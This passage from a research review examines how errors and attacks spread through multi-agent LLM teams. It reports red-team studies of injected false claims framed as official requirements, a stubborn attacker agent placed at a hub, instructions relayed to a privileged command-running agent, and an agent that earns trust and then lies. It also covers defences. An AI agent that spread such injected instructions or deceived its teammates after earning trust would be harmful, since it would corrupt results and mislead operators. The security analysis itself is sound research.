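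These experiments therefore do not show how often a manager with several workers makes mistakes on ordinary benchmark tasks. They also do not directly show that workers become careless when they know a gate will check their work, because the basic team had no gate and Srinivasan and colleagues left teams with reviewers out of their analysis of testing, discovering and fixing. Sagan's worry about overconfidence remains plausible for AI agents, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

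Each of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams used a single Claude model for all its agents. Models from other companies might divide responsibility differently, as the mixed results with GPT models suggest. A team that combines different models might also behave differently.

Using a single agent as the standard is also debatable. A program that treats every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost four times the budget. A hospital might reasonably prefer one that catches somewhat fewer cases and leaves money for other patients. A lower safety score is therefore not always a mistake. But a team that never runs its program on patient data cannot know how many cases the program misses, so it has not made an informed choice between cost and safety.

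## Task errors in parallel, supervised and peer-to-peer teams

The goals in the sepsis and recommender tasks conflicted, so every team had to miss at least one. Most benchmark tasks have a right answer and no conflicting goals, and on these a team can do much better or much worse than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They are a different group from the one that compared hundreds of models' wrong answers.

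The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers 260 configurations, each combining one arrangement of agents, one model and one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest was GPT-5, so all of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting objects in Minecraft, fixing software bugs and command-line work.

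Every arrangement had the same tools and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word). But the published success rates per token imply that teams whose agents communicated used about three to five times as many tokens in total as a single agent, presumably because they also read and wrote messages.

### What happens to a worker's mistake

Suppose an agent misreads $48 million in costs as $58 million. What happens next depends on the arrangement:

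- A single agent keeps all its work in one history, so it may notice if a later figure contradicts the $58 million, but no other agent can.
- In an independent team, three agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. The $58 million goes straight into the answer, perhaps next to the correct figure from another agent.
- A centralised team is a star. The orchestrator hands out work to three agents and reads their results over up to five rounds, so it can question the figure before using it.
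- A decentralised team is a small mesh. Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on a consensus, so the other two can challenge the figure or adopt it.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers message each other. Another worker may catch the mistake, or build on it before the orchestrator reads anything.

Kim and colleagues measured how often four types of error appeared in the agents' work.

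| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Wrong number | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgotten context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Misunderstanding between agents | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The independent teams stayed within the baseline range, as we would expect if nobody checks anything. The orchestrator helped most with forgotten context. Hybrid teams had more wrong numbers (26.4%) than the baseline and by far the most misunderstandings (12.4%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors that spread between agents and to overly complicated rules for working together.

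In a small test on web research, teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company did better when the workers, rather than the orchestrator, used the strong model. This held for all three companies, though the differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points. No mixed team matched a team made up entirely of the stronger model.

### Large gains in finance and large losses in planning

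The table shows average success rates. The rates for independent teams on the first three tasks follow from the published percentage changes.

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Minecraft crafting | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
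| Software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The best result came from adding an orchestrator in financial analysis, which raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%, and cut the failure rate by 43%. A question about a company often divides into parts, such as revenue, costs and competitors, that agents can research at the same time. A single agent had to work through its sources one after another and ran out of room to go into depth.

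Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on Minecraft crafting, with relative losses ranging from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. In one task, which was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to a second and crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a job worth doing. The messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for the task.

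The team's extra failures in this example come from dividing work that did not need dividing. No agent misreads anything or passes on a false figure, so a better checker would not have prevented these failures.

### When a single agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. In this model, adding agents helps slightly at an average task, but the benefit shrinks as the single agent's own success rate rises. With standardised variables, the two effects cancel at

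0.040 / 0.236 = 0.170

which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, adding agents tends to lower performance.

This resembles the break-even condition for a reviewer, but a reviewer with a 55% break-even failure rate would be a poor one, because it would spoil a larger share of good results than it repaired of bad ones.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate still predicts performance after they account for similarities among results from the same benchmark. But that relationship is positive, which means that other arrangements tend to do well where a single agent does well, not that the benefit of a team fades. The interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which represents fading benefits, is no longer statistically significant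 in the same test (p = 0.105).

They also report that the threshold made correct predictions for 15 of 16 combinations (94%) of model and benchmark on software bugs and command-line work. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams gives the same percentage, but with only 20 tasks per result, the best team can easily beat the single agent by luck. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 3 of 20 command-line tasks alone, while one of its teams completed 4, another 3, and the other two 1 each.

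The threshold also does not apply to every arrangement. Decentralised teams did better than single agents at office work, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. Independent teams did much worse than single agents at web research, where single agents succeeded only 32% of the time. He adds that the statistical model does not separate the effect of task size from that of the agents' arrangement.

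Results from three newer models give the threshold some support. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. The best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's success rate from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. But a hybrid team was not best for any of the three, although the statistical model had predicted it would be best for all of them. Independent teams did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models but much worse with GPT-5.2.

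### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

Many discussions of agent teams quote two other figures from this study: independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. A Google blog post by Kim and Liu (2026), also titled *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, presents them as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Readers could easily take this to mean that an independent team is 17 times as likely to fail as a single agent.

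In the latest version of the study, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. They put task-level amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by failures between agents.

| | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
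|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate ÷ single agent's | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Trace-level amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |

The second row gives each team type's average failure rate divided by that of single agents. By this measure, independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents, and the other teams failed about as often. The averages seem to cover only the first four benchmarks, but including the other two would change the ratios very little. The ratio varied widely between tasks. It was between 1.5 and 1.9 for Minecraft crafting, depending on the team, and 0.57 for financial analysis with an orchestrator.

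The 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534, or 1.87.

The union bound leads to the same conclusion. If three workers each fail as often as a single agent, the chance that at least one fails is at most three times the single agent's, and reaching 17.2 times would take at least 18 workers. The centralised figure of 4.4 is also above the limit of 4 for three workers and an orchestrator. Workers might fail more often than a single agent because each has less of the budget, but the ceiling of 1.87 applies however often they fail.

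Banu derives the same limit for independent workers and warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as literal estimates. Banu still regards the figures as evidence that an orchestrator suppresses errors, but describes them as ratios of failure rates. The latest version of the study does not describe them that way.

It is unclear how the trace-level figure relates to risk. Independent teams took only 58% more turns than single agents, so 17.2 is not a ratio of total work. These teams have the highest trace-level figure, although their agents never communicate and had no misunderstandings. By a separate measure, their rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's, while teams whose agents communicated had a rate 22.7% lower.

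An earlier version, with 180 configurations, reported that amplification did more damage on tasks with many tools. This effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks, and amplification on its own had no clear effect on success either. They now think inefficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does.

### Joining answers is not voting

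The poor results for independent teams are weak evidence about whether redundancy reduces errors. Suppose three agents answer the same question, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If an aggregator pastes their answers together, the result contains at least one wrong answer 49% of the time, whereas a majority vote is wrong only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues pasted the answers together because they wanted to measure the effect of parallel work without any correction.

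Voting also requires agents to answer the same question. As He points out, workers on different subtasks provide no redundancy, because every part has to succeed. If three agents split a financial report into revenue, costs and competitors, only one of them produces an answer on costs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Communication takes tokens that an agent could otherwise use for reasoning. With 4,800 reasoning tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn over 7.2 turns, while a hybrid team has about 110 per turn over 44.3. Turns also increase faster than the number of agents. Ten agents would take about 157 turns, with about 30 tokens per turn, if the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data holds beyond the nine agents in their largest teams.

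*PACE* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a formula. If K agents communicate over T rounds, and C is the total number of tokens taken up by their instructions and message histories, a total budget of B leaves each agent, in each round,

(B − C) / (K × T)

Suppose the budget is 4,800 tokens, and each agent's instructions and messages take up 300 of them. A single agent that answers in one round has 4,500 tokens for reasoning. Three agents that talk for three rounds have 433 each per round.

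Splitting up the work can also lose information, because an agent's message rarely includes all the information it has. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested models from several families on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. This fits the Minecraft results, where each step depended on the last, but does not contradict the gains in finance, where agents could look at different documents.

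Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, developed a mathematical model of when a team of agents that vote does better than one agent that thinks for longer on the same budget. Three things limit the team: similar agents make some of the same mistakes, messages lose information, and an agent can read only so much text at once.

The last limit, on how much the hub can read, determines how large a star can be. If the hub can read W tokens and each message has m tokens, it can use at most W / m messages. For example, a hub that can read 8,000 tokens can take 40 messages of 200 tokens. A larger team needs a tree, in which small groups vote and pass their results up to the next level. Trees are useful only because of this reading limit. Liu and colleagues prove that a hub that could read everything would do at least as well as any tree, since each level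 of a tree can lose information but cannot add any.

To see whether a tree works, consider a yes/no question and agents that are slightly better than chance. An agent's edge is how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. If three agents are each right 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 57.5% of the time, so the edge grows by half, from 5 points to 7.5. With shared errors and imperfect messages, each level multiplies a small edge by

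α = γ(ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, equivalent to φ in earlier sections. The factor γ is 1 if the receiver always understands a vote correctly and falls by 0.02 for every 1% of votes it misreads. The 1.5 is specific to groups of three. The correlation of 0.39 in the table is the average Kohli measured among nine model judges.

| Correlation of errors | Votes misread | Edge multiplied at each level by | Change in edge from doubling the number of agents |
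|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.50 | +29% |
| 0.39 | 0% | 1.31 | +18% |
| 0.39 | 5% | 1.17 | +11% |
| 0.39 | 12.5% | 0.98 | −1% |

If α is at or below 1, each level weakens the edge, and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss. This is the phase transition in the paper's title. If α is above 1, the edge grows until lost information stops it from growing further.

Even if a team improves as it grows, a single agent might improve more with the same budget. Liu and colleagues describe the team's growth by an exponent s, which is ln α / ln 3 for groups of three, and the single agent's growth by an exponent β. While the edge is still growing, a team can outperform a single agent only if s is greater than β, meaning that doubling the number of agents increases the edge by more than doubling one agent's budget does. In the third row of the table, a team does better only if doubling one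 agent's budget would increase its edge by less than 11% and the total budget is large enough.

In this model, relaying a message does not help, because an edge passed along a chain of L messages shrinks to γᴸ times its original size. If agents misread 5% of votes, 59% of the edge remains after five messages. A chain can still do better than its first agent if later agents add evidence or check the work.

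Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations that followed the model's own assumptions. They note that Kim and colleagues found similar bottlenecks, but nobody has estimated α, s and β for those teams. The model also assumes that all agents judge the same thing, so it does not cover the finance teams' main advantage, that different agents could research different parts of a question.

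### Searching for software flaws alone and together

A search for security flaws is easier to divide than most tasks, because each agent can search a different place. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could choose where to look. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

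The coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, about half of the team's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient, but the independent agents found too few flaws for the experiment to detect a modest difference.

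The team's advantage may therefore have come mostly from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Developers could give independent agents some of that freedom by assigning them more of the code. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but the experiment did not measure how much this contributed.

The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Together, the two methods found 275 different flaws. An agent that overlooked a flaw did not damage the other agents' work, and another agent could still find it.

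## How network shape decides the reach of one faulty or hostile agent

In most teams, agents build on each other's messages, so one agent's false claim can spread into everyone's work. How far it spreads depends partly on which agents read whose messages.

### When a false claim feeds on itself

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as something agents catch from one another. In each round, an agent without the claim has a probability β of adopting it from each neighbour that holds it. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, for instance because it checks a source. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim now, its chance in the next round is

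(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ))

where the product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. If β is 20%, an agent with one misled neighbour has a 20% chance of adopting the claim, and an agent with three has a 49% chance.

While few agents hold the claim, its spread eventually changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, a measure of how quickly repetition multiplies. The claim therefore grows from a small start only if

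βλ > δ

To find λ, give every agent the number 1. In each round, replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The average factor by which the numbers eventually grow per round is λ. For six agents:

- In a mesh, each agent reads five others, so every number goes from 1 to 5 to 25, and λ is 5.
- In a star, the hub reads five leaves and each leaf reads only the hub. The hub's number goes 1, 5, 5, 25, 25 and each leaf's goes 1, 1, 5, 5, 25. The numbers grow fivefold every two rounds, so λ is √5, or about 2.2.
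- In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number follows a round later, and after six rounds every number is 0, so λ is 0.

Suppose β is 10% and δ is 30%. In the mesh, βλ is 0.5, which is above δ, so the claim spreads. In the star, βλ is 0.22, which is below δ, so the claim dies out even though each agent is just as likely to accept it.

A claim can still reach the end of a one-way chain. If each agent passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the sixth agent in 59% of runs. But no agent gets its own claim back from another agent and takes it as confirmation. A single backward link makes this possible. If a reviewer at the end of the chain sends comments to the writer before it, the two form a loop, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

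### Where the model and the data part

Xie and colleagues tested the model on teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 runs for each shape. They planted a meaningless codeword in one agent and counted how many agents repeated it. The values of λ in the table are for five agents.

| Shape | λ | Fitted β | βλ | Fitted δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |
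| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword reached nearly every agent in the chain, even though the chain fails the growth condition. Agents almost never dropped the codeword, so one pass was enough. With δ this close to zero, the star and the mesh both meet the condition easily, so it explains little about how they differ.

The fitted β is also suspicious, because it should describe how readily an agent accepts what a neighbour tells it, yet it is much lower in the mesh than in the chain. The model assumes that each neighbour gets an independent chance to persuade an agent. But an agent that ignores a codeword from one neighbour may well ignore it from the next, or it may pay less attention to each message when it has four to read. The mesh's λ is twice the star's, but its βλ is only about 10% higher.

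The close fit is weak evidence for the model, since each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only four points. The fitted model also starts every agent at the same level, so fitting it does not test whether the codeword's entry point matters. On records of real attacks, its predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points.

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues tested the point of entry by putting an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, using two common frameworks for building star-shaped teams. When the hub received the notice, all the agents adopted it in both frameworks. When a worker received it, an average of 9.7% of agents adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so even the worker given the notice apparently often failed to repeat it. The low figures may therefore reflect workers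 not passing the notice on as well as hubs not accepting it.

The wording of a claim could matter more than the shape of the network. When the researchers inserted a false claim directly into a message, attacks on most teams succeeded close to 0% of the time. When they presented it as an official requirement or a security warning, the success rate rose to 77–100% in five frameworks, which included chains, meshes and a star. In CrewAI, also a star, the rate was 32–52%.

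### Making messages less contagious

Developers can also lower β without changing the network. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that splits each message into separate claims, checks them against claims it has already confirmed, and returns any that contradict those to the sender. In a star network of four agents, the layer's fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents reached from 80% to 18%.

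The claim should still have spread under the growth condition, because βλ was 0.12 and δ was zero. But at 12% growth per round, its reach takes about six rounds to double, and the task ended before it got far. For a team that works for a few rounds, the speed of spread matters more than whether the claim would eventually take over. A low β gives less protection to an agent team that runs for weeks.

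The layer had to block claims as well as detect them. Without blocking, only 3.1% of runs avoided a corrupted result, compared with 2.2% with no defence. With every part working, 89% to 94% of runs avoided one, depending on the setting. The strictest setting used nearly three times as many tokens per safe result as the fastest. Nobody adapted the attacks to this layer, so these rates have the same weakness as other fixed tests.

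### One stubborn agent at the hub or the edge

Agents that discuss a question do more than catch claims, since they also weigh what they hear against what they already believe. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people's opinions change in groups. An agent's belief is a set of probabilities for the possible answers. Its next belief is

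γ × original belief + (1 − γ)[α × current belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average]

A high γ keeps an agent close to its original answer, and a high α makes it update slowly. If the honest agents have a γ of zero, one attacker that never changes its answer will eventually bring every agent connected to it to that answer. The attacker's position then affects only how long this takes. If the honest agents have a γ above zero, position also affects which answers they settle on.

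Abedini and colleagues tested the predictions with teams of six, using six models that included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The teams answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool to use. One agent was told to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. The attack success rate was the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all of them got right without an attacker.

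| Attacker's position | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% |
| Any agent in a mesh | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 24% |

The order was the same across the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

The opinion model, fitted to the first seven rounds of discussion, also explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs over the last three. Beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, and settled beliefs are easy to predict, which makes the close fit less impressive. The measured success rates do not depend on the model being right.

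### Why position matters more than the number of agents

The opinion model gives a formula for the attacker's share of the team's final average belief. Let N be the number of agents, w the share of attention that honest agents give the attacker when they can also read others, and ψ the weight that an honest agent ultimately gives to its neighbours rather than to its original belief. The attacker's share is

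- at the hub: 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N
- in a mesh: 1/N + wψ(N − 1) / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]
- at a leaf: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

The table shows the results of these formulas when each agent gives equal weight to its neighbours and its own original beliefs (ψ = 0.5) and divides its attention equally among the agents it reads.

| Agents | Attacker at hub | Attacker in mesh | Attacker at leaf |
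|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58% | 31% | 23% |
| 12 | 54% | 16% | 11% |
| 60 | 51% | 3% | 2% |

Making the team ten times larger barely affects an attacker at the hub. Each new leaf reads only the hub, so it is exposed to the attacker but does not compete with it for the other leaves' attention. For the same reason, w does not appear in the hub formula. In a mesh, each new honest agent takes some attention away from the attacker and also supports the other honest agents. An attacker at a leaf must first persuade a hub that reads all the other leaves, and the hub must then persuade those leaves.

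These benefits disappear if the attacker can hold every agent's attention. An attacker that always gets 30% of that attention would keep a share of about 23% in a mesh and 9% at a leaf, regardless of the number of agents.

In the experiments, increasing teams from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success, but helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Abedini and colleagues also found that honest agents told to be more stubborn and persuasive were usually harder to mislead. But stubborn agents are slower to accept a correction, so this defence has a drawback when there is no attacker.

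Another defence reduces the attention an unreliable agent receives. The system's owner scores agents on questions with known answers and tells each agent how much to trust the others. With GPT-5 mini, this cut attack success from 19% to 2%, averaged across the three positions. An attacker that answered the test questions correctly and then began to lie raised attack success to 83%, because the other agents trusted it. When the owner kept updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions, attack success fell to 35%, still higher than with no trust scores. The method also needs a supply of questions with known answers.

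### The distance to an agent that can do damage

An attacker may need to reach only one privileged agent in a team, one that can delete files or run commands. In *Tipping the Dominos*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this danger in three agent frameworks, each arranged in turn as a tree, chain, star, ring and mesh. Their attacks began in outside content read by an agent at the edge of the network. The privileged agent took instructions only from other agents.

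Two existing attacks that worked on single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts never got these teams to perform a harmful action. The comparison favours the teams, because an attack on a single agent counted as successful even if the agent only clicked on a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong output. The researchers' own attack, designed around the network's shape, succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts, depending on the configuration. An extra agent between the attacker and the target can therefore stop an attack that doesn't account for it, but offer only limited protection against an attack designed to get past it.

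The average success rates for the five shapes, calculated from the published results, were:

| Shape | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Star | 64% |
| Tree | 61% |
| Ring | 57% |
| Chain | 54% |
| Mesh | 51% |

The privileged agent was two hops from the entry point in the star and six hops away in the chain. The attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower in the chain, which fits the idea that distance protects, since each hop gives an agent another chance to reject or garble the instruction. But that is a small drop for four extra hops, and the mesh had the lowest rate even though its shortest route was only three hops. Liang and colleagues suggest that the mesh's many overlapping conversations gave agents more chances to dilute or filter the instruction.

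The experiment did not vary the number of hops within a single network shape, so it cannot separate the effect of hops from that of whatever else changed with them. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of shape. Attacks that ignored the network's layout did much worse, but keeping the layout secret may not help much, because the researchers could usually work it out from outside the network.

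Liang and colleagues found that an attack starting at a leaf did best in the star, which seems to contradict Abedini and colleagues, whose stubborn agent was weakest at a leaf. The hubs' different roles probably explain the difference. In Abedini's experiment, the hub compared five agents' answers to the same question, so four honest leaves could outweigh the attacker. In Liang's, the hubs coordinated work. They had little reason to object to a request that looked like a normal part of the task, and no competing answers to compare it with.

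### Faulty agents and hostile ones

Research on this question began with faulty agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, corrupted agents in three kinds of team. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent oversaw the others, by 10.5% in flat teams without a leader, and by 23.7% in linear teams. They attribute the hierarchy's smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which saw several agents' versions of the same work and could recover from a bad one.

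They made agents faulty either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. With GPT-3.5, inserted errors did slightly more damage. The agents with rewritten instructions gradually stopped following the instruction to make errors and began correcting them when other agents asked, so they were only a mild test of how a network handles a hostile agent.

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites this work and NetSafe, another 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, to support the view that network structure affects how far a compromise spreads. Later experiments confirm that general view, but they do not support a fixed ranking of shapes. Linear teams did worst with faulty agents, whereas chains were among the harder shapes for the attack in *Tipping the Dominos*.

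These results are compatible because a chain can be vulnerable to one agent's mistake yet relatively hard for an attacker to steer. One faulty agent can spoil the final answer if no other agent does the same work. But an attacker who wants a particular agent to run a command needs every agent before it to pass the command along.

More links can also help with random faults. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30 random networks of agents and asked them to give a valid move in chess problems. In every round, each agent had the same chance of giving a random response. The researchers raised that chance in steps from 0 to 100% and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks kept much higher accuracy than a single agent, and those with more agents and more links generally kept more of their accuracy.

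Random responses tend to disagree, and an agent that fails in one round may recover in the next. Honest agents can then outweigh the error, and each extra link gives an agent more answers to compare. But an attacker that repeats the same wrong answer in every round may reach more agents through the extra links. The benefit that Zhou and colleagues measured therefore applies to agents that fail at random. It is less relevant to agents that share a misconception, because their wrong answers also agree.

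In one comparison of two networks with the same number of agents and links, the hierarchical network was more resilient than the centralised one. This agrees with the ranking by Huang and colleagues, but one pair is not enough to establish a rule.

### A sound hub and a compromised one

A hub reads every other agent's work and sends messages to all of them, so it can correct their mistakes or mislead them all. Most of the experiments that show a benefit from hubs involve a reliable hub and faulty workers, as with the orchestrators that reduced some errors on ordinary tasks. The experiments that show hubs to be dangerous corrupt the hub itself or use it to relay an instruction.

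The results from Abedini and colleagues allow a rough comparison of star and mesh networks. An attacker who takes over one of six agents at random gets the hub of a star one time in six. The expected success rate in a star is then 65% × 1/6 for the hub plus 24% × 5/6 for the other agents, or about 31%. The rate in a mesh is 33%, so the star is no more vulnerable on average, although its risk is concentrated in the hub.

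However, attackers do not choose agents at random. If they take over the hub in more than about 22% of attacks, the mesh is safer. They could easily exceed that share if the hub reads web pages or users' files. A hub that reads only the workers' messages is harder to reach directly, though a worker can still pass harmful content to it.

A sound hub also needs a way to recognise mistakes. It can compare answers when several workers do the same task, but if each worker has a different task, it needs the original evidence. Checking may explain a difference between the two stars that Xie and colleagues tested. CrewAI's manager validates the workers' contributions, while LangGraph's supervisor mainly chooses who works next and collects the results. Attacks succeeded much less often in CrewAI, but the researchers did not test whether validation was the reason.

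In some networks, shared memory acts as a hub that the diagram leaves out. If every agent reads and writes the same memory, a false entry can reach all of them even if they never message each other, because the memory does not filter out mistakes. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* warns that shared memory also makes a compromise much harder to undo than in a single agent. Removing the hostile agent does not remove what it wrote, and the other agents may already have relied on it.
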